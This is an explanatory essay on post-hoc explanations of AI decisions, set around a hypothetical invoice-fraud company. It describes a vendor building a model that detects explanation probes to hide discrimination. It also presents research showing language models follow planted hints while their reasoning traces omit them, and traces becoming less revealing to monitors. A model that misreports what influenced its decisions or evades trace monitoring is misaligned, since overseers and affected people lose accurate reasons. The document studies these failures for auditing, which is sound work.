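A dishonest vendor can build a model to look good when it is explained. Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP run the model on could never occur, such as an invoice from a supplier registered yesterday with ten years of payment history. The vendor can make the model detect these impossible invoices and score them by a harmless rule, while it scores real invoices by the supplier's nationality. The explanation then mostly describes the harmless rule. Researchers demonstrated this attack in 2020 with models that discriminated on real data but appeared unbiased under both methods. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a related proof that a company can pass off an unfair model as fair, even if its predictions are public, when the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't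 inspect the model itself.

Choosing among true explanations is easier still, because it requires no tampering with the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, a rejected loan applicant who is told that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender withheld that explanation, even though it involves only one change and he says he prefers explanations with the fewest changes.

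Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could catch such a lender. They trained a model on a standard dataset for predicting income and generated ten candidate counterfactuals for each person. Their simulated provider then avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code and could regenerate all ten candidates. When the provider claimed to choose the candidate closest to the original case, the auditor could see that some choices broke that rule. When the provider claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no violations among the first ten people, because many candidates tied, but found 8 among the first 100.

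An auditor who doesn't know the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, is worse off. In a larger test, the researchers varied the seeds over 200 runs, each covering the same 500 people, and paired every run that avoided the sensitive features with one that didn't. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the explanations that hid the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average, so they looked better by a common measure of quality. Even with full access, an auditor who reruns the code can confirm that the stated procedure could have produced an explanation, but not that the provider disclosed every run it made.

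*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) limits its criticism to settings where the provider and the recipient of an explanation want different things. Stage A of the invoice example mostly lacks this conflict, because the company and its clerks both want to find fraud. At stage B, however, the company chooses the model, the method and the explanation, and explains itself to a supplier who wants to be paid.

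Rawal and colleagues offer a partial defence, a test called AXE. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for them match its output for the case in question. AXE never runs the model on impossible cases, so the 2020 attack doesn't work against it, and it detected the manipulated explanations every time. But AXE only measures whether a feature predicts the output, and as Rudin's COMPAS example shows, race can predict the output of a model that never uses race.

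### Rudin's case for interpretable models, and the replies

Rudin argues for using interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, because an explanation made after the fact can differ from the model it approximates. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

Rudin also makes two practical arguments about the people who work with a model. The first is that they often have relevant information the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to add that themselves, and Rudin suspects many don't know it's left out. An accounts clerk is in a similar position if a supplier phoned last week to announce its new bank. With a short list of points, the clerk can see what the score already includes and take off the points for changed bank details. The second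 argument is about data entry errors. If people mistype 1% of the 130 or so factors that COMPAS needs, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the questionnaires contain at least one.

Besides COMPAS, Rudin cites a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid as evidence against the common claim that black boxes predict better. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Understanding the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions far more than the choice of algorithm did.

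*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) includes a comparison, with 386 evaluations in four collections of datasets, that only partly supports Rudin. An explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose feature contributions a person can inspect, came within 2 percentage points of CatBoost, a leading tree-based black box, in every collection, and was marginally ahead in one. Logistic regression, a much simpler method Rudin also recommends, trailed CatBoost by 4 to 9 points. The best black boxes have also improved, and a tabular foundation model, which makes predictions for a new table without being retrained on it, beat the explainable boosting machine by 1.4 to 5.1 points.

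These averages are not decisive, because the evaluations used at most 1,600 training rows and fixed datasets. Rudin objects that fixed datasets leave out the stage at which people study a model and improve the data. Accuracy is also a poor measure for fraud, since a model that never flags anything is right about nearly every invoice. For the two-feature model, at least, there is no trade-off, because the rule "hold if the supplier is new and its bank details have changed" makes the same decisions as the existing model.

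Eisenberg and colleagues built their own model to narrow the gap. It uses the foundation model to find similar past cases, then fits a simple linear rule for the new case. It came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of the foundation model. Its feature contributions add up exactly to the linear score, so a person can follow that last step. But the contributions don't show how the features affected the choice of similar cases, so a feature with a weight of zero may still have changed the result.

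Another reply is that interpretable models have their own version of the disagreement problem. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of training additive models and found that equally accurate ones could contradict each other. Those that used only a few features could also miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. With an interpretable model, the supplier can learn the true reason that particular model held the payment, but not whether it is a good reason.

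In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) argues that scientists can use approximate explanations of a model, just as they use other simplified models, if they state the explanations' limits and test what they suggest. In Oh's main example, researchers used explanations of a model trained on pancreatic tissue to hypothesize that certain clusters of cells lie closer to fat cells in type 2 diabetes. They then measured the distances and tested the difference statistically. It hardly mattered whether the explanation was perfectly faithful to the model, because the evidence came from the measurements.

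Oh limits the argument to scientific research, but part of it applies to stage A. A clerk who sees "changed bank details" and calls the supplier on the old telephone number is also testing a hypothesis. Nobody tests it if the company holds the payment automatically and later sends the supplier the same three words.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism but thinks the remedy is outdated, since a decision tree can't replace a large language model. Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts from the documents and a Bayesian network to reason from them. Experts would draw up the network, a diagram of explicit probabilities, in advance, and an affected person could dispute a particular link in it. The proposal is still a design, and Leonelli describes translating language into the network's variables as its most uncertain part.

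### Checks a company can run

The company can first check whether it needs a post-hoc explanation at all. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying additive models before anything more complex, and measuring the gain at each step. Rudin proposes that the law should require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A company can also do this voluntarily.

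If the company keeps the black box, it should settle the explanation procedure before looking at any explanations. It should write down the baseline, the method, and the rules for choosing among several counterfactuals and breaking ties. Hinns and colleagues would also record the random seeds and the computing budget, stated as a number of model runs because a time limit gives different results on different machines. The company can then repeat a sample of explanations with other seeds and other reasonable baselines. If the top-ranked feature keeps changing, a clerk shouldn't see it as *the* reason.

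A more direct check is to use the explanation to predict the model's result in another case, then run the model on that case. A reader of "new supplier: 0.30" will have some idea of what would happen to an established supplier. Running the model on that supplier gives the actual score, which is 0.30 under the existing model and 0.50 under the additive one. If the features are yes-or-no, the company can also try changing each one alone, and then every pair. If this search finds a change that releases the payment, no smaller number of changes would have done so, which makes the result a strong counterfactual by that measure.

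Numerical scores for the quality of explanations deserve some suspicion, because a cruder model can be easier to explain but less accurate. One popular test removes the highest-ranked features in turn and checks how steadily the model's confidence falls. When Eisenberg and colleagues removed a component from their model, its accuracy dropped from 90% to 76%, but its score on this test improved from 0.53 to 0.61.

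Finally, the company can test its advice. Before telling a supplier that going back to the old bank account would release the payment, it can run the model on the invoice with the old account restored, and on a few dozen variants with slightly different amounts and dates. If the model would still hold some of them, the supplier needs to know that.

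## What language models say about their own reasons

At stage C the invoice company runs an agent built on a language model, which can write an explanation of its own actions. Suppose the agent closes a supplier's account and the supplier asks why. The company can look for the reason in three places.

The software around the model keeps the action log, which shows that the agent opened the invoice, looked up the supplier, read an email thread and closed the account. The reasoning trace is the text the model wrote while working towards that step. In it, the model wrote that the supplier was new and its bank details had changed, and concluded that the invoice was probably fraudulent. A manager can also ask the agent for its reasons after the complaint arrives. The agent will give a justification, usually a fluent one, and in this case it repeats the same two points. Neither the trace nor the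 justification mentions that a colleague from purchasing had called the supplier a nuisance in the email thread.

A complete log can show that the agent read the thread before it closed the account, but not whether the thread made any difference. The trace can show what the model wrote before it acted, and that text can affect the action because the model reads it as it continues. The justification came too late to affect the action. It may still be accurate, but if the manager asks in a new conversation and supplies only the log, the model has the same evidence as any other reader of the log.

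### Testing a trace with a hint

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. Researchers can't look that information up directly, so they add an influence and see whether the trace mentions it. They give the model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they treat the hint as the cause and look for it in the trace.

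acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

Anthropic ran this test in its 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, using six kinds of hint on questions from two standard academic benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers that changed, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39% (reported in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace doesn't necessarily disclose what influenced the answer.

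Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models anyone can download, using 498 questions. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 changed answers. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to their size. The kind of hint mattered too:

| What the hint claimed | Changed answers whose trace acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
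| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The first two rows matter most for the invoice agent, because company files are full of colleagues' opinions and earlier decisions about the same supplier and rarely contain stolen answer keys.

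DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, so the overall rise from 25% and 39% to 69.7% should not be read as a measure of progress. Young attributes the change in DeepSeek-R1's rate to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Within Young's test, though, newer models scored higher than older related ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reached 89.9%, compared with 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for QwQ-32B.

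The measured rate of acknowledgement can change a lot depending on how acknowledgement is defined. The rates above come from a language model that judged whether each trace depended on the hint. A second procedure, which began by searching for telltale words, found acknowledgement in 97.3% of the professor cases instead of 53.9%. The results can differ because a trace can mention the professor and then argue as if the professor's opinion had played no part.

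A company that stores only the agent's final messages would lose most of the references to the hint. With a keyword search, Young found these references in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

Results for commercial models were less encouraging. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) put wrong hints into medical questions. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025. They mentioned the hint in 20.7% of responses overall, with 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta's percentages can't be compared with Young's because they include responses in which the model ignored the hint and so had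 less reason to mention it.

### Influences that arrive during the work

Most of these tests put the hint in the question itself, but an agent picks up much of its information along the way, from files, searches and emails. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location of the hint matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of the user's leanings, such as political views. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a fetched document. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

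Gema and colleagues counted a trace only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not if it merely mentioned the preference. On all 15 models, traces recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The rate was lowest on every model when both conditions held. Both hold for the purchasing colleague's email, because the agent fetched it and the colleague expressed irritation without recommending anything.

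The gap between the two routes ranged from 8 percentage points on one model to 77 on another. The measure doesn't prove that the evidence changed each answer, since some may have matched the user's preference anyway. But the text was identical on both routes, so its wording can't explain the gap.

Telling models to name their sources has had mixed results. When Gema and colleagues did so, the difference in unrecorded tailoring between the routes shrank on seven models and grew on four. On four of the seven, it shrank mainly because more tailoring went unrecorded when the evidence was in the user's message. Mehta told models to look for hints and report any that were present. Every response then mentioned the hint, but 68.2% of responses to control questions without a hint also reported one. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow the hints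 more often. A company that orders its agent to disclose every influence could therefore end up with records of influences that never existed.

### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to the hint test itself. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of small operations, and any readable account must omit most of them. A trace that leaves out the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

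Researchers took traces that had failed the hint test on three small models and ran other tests on them. One test replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace had some effect on it. Another trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. On some models, more than half of the traces that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

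Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for the same question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, which fits the idea that a single trace includes only part of a longer account. The other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a data tag or a visual mark, further attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

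The objection is right about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the supplier much. The company has one trace of one decision, and the supplier wants to know about what that trace left out. If the colleague's remark changed the decision, a true but incomplete account of the bank details is still the wrong answer to the supplier's question.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid planted hints altogether. They use the check that a company can run on feature attributions, which is to see whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer in a similar case. A language model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a real patient who differs in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the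 share of correct predictions, the score is:

gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. So a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information that another model's explanation lacks.

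Most of the errors remained, however, and 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was reasonable, and anyone who read only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

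### What a model can report about its internal state

A justification given afterwards would deserve more trust if models could examine their own earlier processing, but Mehta's results are only weak evidence that they can. After each response, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of the ordinary trials, the model said it had noticed the hint, and Mehta infers that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. However, the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, so a model could have found it by rereading the text, whether or not it had noticed it the first time.

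*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets conditions for counting a model's report on its internal state as introspection. The report must be accurate and must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must not pass through text the model has already written, which rules out reports based on rereading that text. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it, though Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that this happens.

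Lindsey tested for this by altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each concept, such as text in capital letters, produces a characteristic pattern in these numbers. Lindsey added such a pattern and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey warns that even in a successful report, the further details may be invented.

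In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations before that point, it accepted the word as intended. Its answer depended on an earlier internal state, so it wasn't pure invention. The experiment also shows that a model can, in some sense sincerely, claim an intention that somebody else planted.

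Later experiments support the basic finding. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injected pattern before asking about it, so the conversation read the same with and without the injection. The responses still carried some information about which concept had been injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise found that reports tracked changes to the internal state while the visible text stayed fixed. These experiments tested only single concepts that researchers inserted. They didn't test whether a model can report why one consideration outweighed another in a decision about a supplier, which is a much harder task.

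Researchers can also examine a model's activations directly instead of relying on its report. Zaman and Srivastava translated a model's intermediate states into words to follow hint-related concepts through the computation, even where the written trace never mentioned them. Because a concept can be present without being used, they also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the trace. Roughly, they gave the model the original question together with the trace it wrote under the hint, and checked whether the answer still changed. They found that a trace could carry part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

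For the closed account, such methods could in principle show whether the idea of a troublesome supplier was active while the agent wrote about bank details, and whether it affected the decision. But Zaman and Srivastava knew which hint to look for because they had put it there, while the company would have to suspect the email first. It would also need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet normally don't have. Developers do have this access, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes analyses of model internals in its alignment assessment. These analyses help people judge a model before release, but they don't explain what it later did with one customer's invoice. For now, work on activations can sometimes confirm or reject a particular suspicion about a decision, but it can't yet supply a full list of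 the reasons.

### Reading traces to find faults

Traces can still be useful when some of them are unfaithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring traces for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. If the agent's trace had included "purchasing dislikes this supplier, so close the account", the company would have found a fault, even if many other traces were incomplete.

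Traces probably work best for this purpose when the fault is blatant or the task is hard. In Young's test, they acknowledged illicit hints more than twice as often as they acknowledged references to an earlier answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, and others that models sometimes keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A decision to close an account based on two warning signs may be easy enough for a current model to make without written reasoning.

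The trace helped only a little with subtle influences. Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether answers had been tailored to a user's preference. They measured how often it would rank a tailored answer above an untailored one, where guessing gives 0.5, and it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 with the trace. The trace added 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when it came from a tool. A weaker judge gained slightly more in both situations.

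Traces can also become more or less useful as a model changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and tested it with wrong hints during training. As training went on, the traces less often mentioned the hints the model had followed. A modified training method made the traces more faithful without reducing accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces are less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's. A company that relies on traces should therefore repeat its hint tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

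A reasoning trace can be good enough for an internal reviewer, who is looking for problems and can act on any it reveals. The same trace can be too weak for the supplier, who is being asked to accept that nothing beyond the stated reasons influenced the decision. The absence of a bad reason from the trace is poor evidence of that.

### A record made at the time

In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) argues that institutions need a record of reasoning as it occurred, not a summary written afterwards. Seck also considers ordinary logs inadequate because they record the system's behaviour but not its reasoning. The proposed system splits a decision into steps of nine types, including retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging a provisional conclusion. Each step writes its result to a ledger as it runs. When the model chooses its own next step, the software records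 the choice and the stated reason before running the step. Each entry also contains a code calculated from the entry and the previous code, so that any later alteration can be detected.

Seck tried this on 11 appeals against refusals to authorise medical treatment. The method reached 91% accuracy, and the wrong decisions went to a person before they took effect. Two simpler agents reached 55% and 45%, and each carried out five or six wrong decisions without alerting anyone. The result is promising, but it comes from very few cases, and the trial didn't test whether the reasons in the ledger were the ones that produced the decisions.

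An ordinary reasoning trace meets half of Seck's demand. Its real advantage over a justification is that the model writes it at the time, so nobody has shaped it to fit a complaint that arrives three weeks later. But the hint tests show that a text written during the reasoning isn't necessarily a record of the reasoning. Seck's ledger narrows the problem by letting a reviewer see which sources were consulted and which rules were checked at each step. Within each step, however, a language model still writes the reasons and can leave something out, as it can in a trace. The codes prove that nobody has changed the text since, but not that it was faithful to begin with.

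A company that wants to know whether the colleague's email mattered would do better to run the hint test on its own case. Because the agent's output varies, the company can run it a few dozen times on the same invoice and files without the email thread, then compare the results with as many runs that include the thread. If the agent closes the account far more often when the thread is there, the email mattered, regardless of what the trace contains. The company can run this test only if it has saved every document the agent read, along with the agent's instructions, settings and exact model version. If the vendor has withdrawn that version by the time the supplier complains, the company can no longer test the model that made the decision.

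## The argument that an explanation afterwards is enough

A company can accept all these faults in post-hoc explanations and still think them good enough for stage A, where the fraud score only orders the clerks' queue. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. An explanation need only serve the purposes it has in a given use.
2. When a system only advises people inside an organisation, those purposes are to find the system's faults and to tell users when to look closer.
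3. A suggestion that users can check serves those purposes, even if it isn't fully faithful to the model.
4. Errors in such a use are cheap, reversible and noticed.

If all four are true, a post-hoc explanation is enough. In *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, Gerdes (2024) argues similarly that an approximate explanation is enough in medicine once developers have tested a system on past cases and then in a trial with real patients.

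The company's other model, which ranks the clerks by how they handle their queues, is a harder case. Suppose only managers can see the ranking, and it is labelled "for information only". It is then as internal and advisory as the fraud score, so the argument should cover it too.

### The purposes of an explanation

An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes between justifying the use of a model in general, telling people how to get a better decision next time (recourse), and helping people contest a decision already made. A job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can plan for next year, but the explanation gives them no grounds to contest this year's rejection.

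Some questions remain however well an AI's output is explained. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts when a patient will die. Explaining how the model reached its prediction would not settle whether the doctor should tell the patient.

It therefore makes sense to judge an explanation by its purpose. Robbins (2019) adds in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, whether a person or a machine makes it. Gerdes mentions a Danish hospital where a black-box model scores knee osteoarthritis to help sort patients waiting for a scan, and suggests the lack of explanation may be acceptable there because the risk is low.

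The weakness of this argument is that the company decides which purposes count. At stage A this hardly matters, because the clerks and the company both want to find fraud, and an honest supplier near the top of the queue has little to contest. With the ranking, a manager wants to know whom to speak to, while a clerk near the bottom wants to know whether the ranking is fair. If the company considers only the manager's purpose, an explanation that doesn't answer the clerk's question will look adequate.

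### Suggestions that users can check

A clerk can check an explanation such as "changed bank details" with the supplier. The supplier's answer is evidence about the invoice itself, so the explanation can be useful even if something else led the model to flag the invoice.

But an unfaithful suggestion can also lead the clerk to clear a bad invoice. Suppose the model flagged the invoice for its round amount, but the explanation named the bank details. The supplier confirms the new account, and the clerk releases the payment without checking the amount. Stage A therefore needs a rule that the suggestion is only a starting point, and that a clerk may not clear an invoice just because the stated concern turned out to be harmless.

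The ranking is much harder to check. Suppose the explanation for a clerk's low position is "slow to close invoices". The manager can confirm this by looking up the times. But the clerk may be good at difficult disputes, and slow because colleagues pass the hardest ones along. The manager has confirmed an input to the model but still doesn't know whether the clerk deserves the position. An invoice raises a factual question, such as whether the supplier or a fraudster changed the account number, which a phone call can often settle.

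### The cost of errors

False alarms at stage A do little harm, and people notice them and can reverse them. A fraudulent invoice near the bottom of the queue may be expensive and go unnoticed, and the company may never recover the money. An explanation doesn't help because nobody opens the file.

The premise that errors are cheap is therefore true of only half the errors at stage A, unless the company does something about the rest, such as having clerks inspect a random sample of low-scored invoices. If they check 300 and find no fraud, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 low-scored invoices are fraudulent. Whether that is enough depends on how large the invoices are.

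Errors in the ranking meet none of the three conditions. Someone can lose a job because of them, a company cannot easily undo a dismissal, and the clerk, who is best placed to notice a mistake, has never seen the ranking. Even if the company later corrects the error, the manager may keep the first impression.

### Tested performance instead of an explanation

Some philosophers think a system can be acceptable without any explanation if it has performed well in tests. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu compare such systems to paracetamol, which doctors and patients trust although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. They trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that run and review them. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating donated organs that anyone would trust less once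 they understood that it lowers a patient's chances for driving a red sports car.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, supports this argument with another imaginary case. A medical tool keeps performing well on varied groups of patients and on new data, and leads to better health than doctors achieved before it. Then a SHAP analysis gives odd results about which inputs mattered. Da Silva would investigate further but leave the tool on the market.

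*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this position from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two.

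| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that emerged after screening had missed them, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row was the main test. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they did, but they did not show that it was better. It did find a larger share of cancers at screening. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that it reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

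The trial shows that an organisation can have good grounds for using a system whose calculation nobody can follow. It is weaker evidence that explanations are unnecessary, because it didn't compare the AI system with and without them. The system also highlighted suspicious areas in the images, which a user can check, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial is therefore closer to stage A than to a case with no explanation. The ScreenTrustCAD study, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews, is more relevant to that case. In that study, AI reading alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as the usual pair of radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

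Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, objects that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the results once people start working with it. Problems with oversight and accountability can make outcomes worse even when the model is more accurate than what it replaced. This is a good objection to relying on a vendor's accuracy figure, but it doesn't apply to the Swedish trial, which measured how well the radiologists and the AI system did together.

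The invoice company could run a similar trial. It could randomly assign half its invoices to a queue ordered by score and half to one ordered by date, then compare how much fraud clerks catch in each. It would also need to check a random sample of the invoices that clerks didn't reach, because no later diagnosis reveals missed fraud the way it reveals disease that screening missed. Good results would justify stage A better than SHAP charts could. But they would hold only for the version tested, because the model, unlike paracetamol, may change when the company retrains it.

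No such trial is possible for the staff ranking, because nothing that happens later reveals which clerk was the best. The company could test whether the ranking predicts managers' appraisals, but then the ranking would score well by repeating the managers' opinions. Huang and Grote describe this as a general problem with models that predict social qualities nobody can measure directly. Developers have to use a stand-in, such as health costs for health needs, and the stand-in can differ from the quality it represents.

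### Whether critics ask more of machines than of people

People often can't explain their own decisions well either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence of this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Experiments summarised in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, support the idea that people overestimate this transparency. Participants said they understood a human expert's decision process better than an algorithm's. When they first had to explain how the person or algorithm would make the decision, they rated their understanding of both lower, but the rating for the human fell more, and in some scenarios the gap disappeared.

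The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies that comparing one mind with one machine leaves out the institutions that check human reasoning. As Da Silva reports the argument, courts, appeals and administrative reviews make up for the limits of individual reasoning by demanding reasons and testing them in public. Da Silva answers that institutions can examine AI systems in the same way, without requiring anyone to explain how the systems work inside.

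It would be unfair to demand a complete account of a model's calculation when nobody demands one of a clerk's brain. But people do have to give reasons for some decisions, and a company can't escape that duty by using a model. A manager who dismissed a clerk on a hunch would have to justify it, so a clerk who asks for the same justification when a model's ranking prompted the dismissal isn't applying a double standard.

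### What moved a decision and what would justify it

Suppose a purchasing manager closes a supplier's account out of dislike, and the supplier is later found to have been sending forged invoices. The forgery would justify closing the account, but it didn't motivate the manager. Philosophers call the dislike a motivating reason and the forgery a normative reason.

*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that post-hoc explanations are presented as motivating reasons but often fail to provide them. Several explanations can fit the same output, and the software constructs them afterwards, so they need not describe how the output was actually produced. Babic and Cohen conclude that such explanations are often a poor guide to future action and a poor basis for blame. The criticism applies best to LIME, which fits a second model to the first. A counterfactual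 that the company has confirmed by running the model is a true statement about the model's behaviour, though it still isn't a motive.

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) recommends treating these outputs as causal explanations, because a black-box model has no recognisable beliefs or concerns that could serve as its reasons. It warns that calling them reasons may lead users to rely on them too much. The company could follow this advice just by labelling the bars on the clerk's screen "what raised the score" instead of "reasons for suspicion".

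In their later work with Savulescu, Babic and Cohen use the distinction to defend black boxes. They argue that people can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and the organisation can give good normative reasons for how it uses the model. They compare this to an American appeals judge, who asks only whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the trial judge made errors, and doesn't try to discover the trial judge's true motives.

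The argument works well at stage A. If the clerk finds a forged account number, that is reason enough to reject the invoice, whatever raised the score. The argument works badly when the complaint is about what caused the decision, because an organisation that needs only a good reason can usually find one afterwards. Suppose a clerk suspects that the ranking penalises people who work part-time. Evidence that the clerk made several mistakes might justify a low position, but it wouldn't show whether working part-time had lowered it.

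Robbins thinks the main moral purpose of explanations is to let people check that a decision didn't rest on unethical or irrelevant considerations. People can do this only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and Robbins argues that they could then write those considerations into an ordinary program. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. This is correct for the two-feature invoice model, since a one-line rule makes the same decisions, but it goes too far in general. A company may know that bank details and payment history are acceptable considerations and nationality is not, without knowing which combinations of the acceptable ones indicate fraud. It can use machine learning to find those combinations in data and still use an explanation to check whether a decision rested on nationality.

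Maclure and Kate Vredenburgh, another philosopher, argue that when a decision affects someone's vital interests, such as health or livelihood, the organisation owes that person reasons, which an opaque system can't supply. Da Silva replies that if this means people must be able to learn how the system works, it would rule out many treatments that doctors already use, including lithium, which they prescribed for decades without understanding its mechanism. If it means that organisations must justify using the system, Da Silva agrees, but says test results and institutional review can provide the justification.

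Da Silva's answer depends on institutions reviewing the tool. A medical tool may have to pass ethics boards, clinical trials, a safety regulator and a hospital's own review, and Da Silva confines the defence to tools that get strong review, especially those with lower risks. A secret staff ranking gets no such review unless the company arranges it. Da Silva also cites a widely used standard for rationing healthcare fairly, which requires public decisions, relevant reasons and a chance to appeal. The ranking doesn't meet the first requirement because the clerks don't know it exists.

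### Contesting a decision

A post-hoc explanation is tested most when someone contests a decision, because the person receiving it believes the decision is wrong and the organisation supplying it may prefer not to find out. Huang and Grote ask only for enough information to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision.

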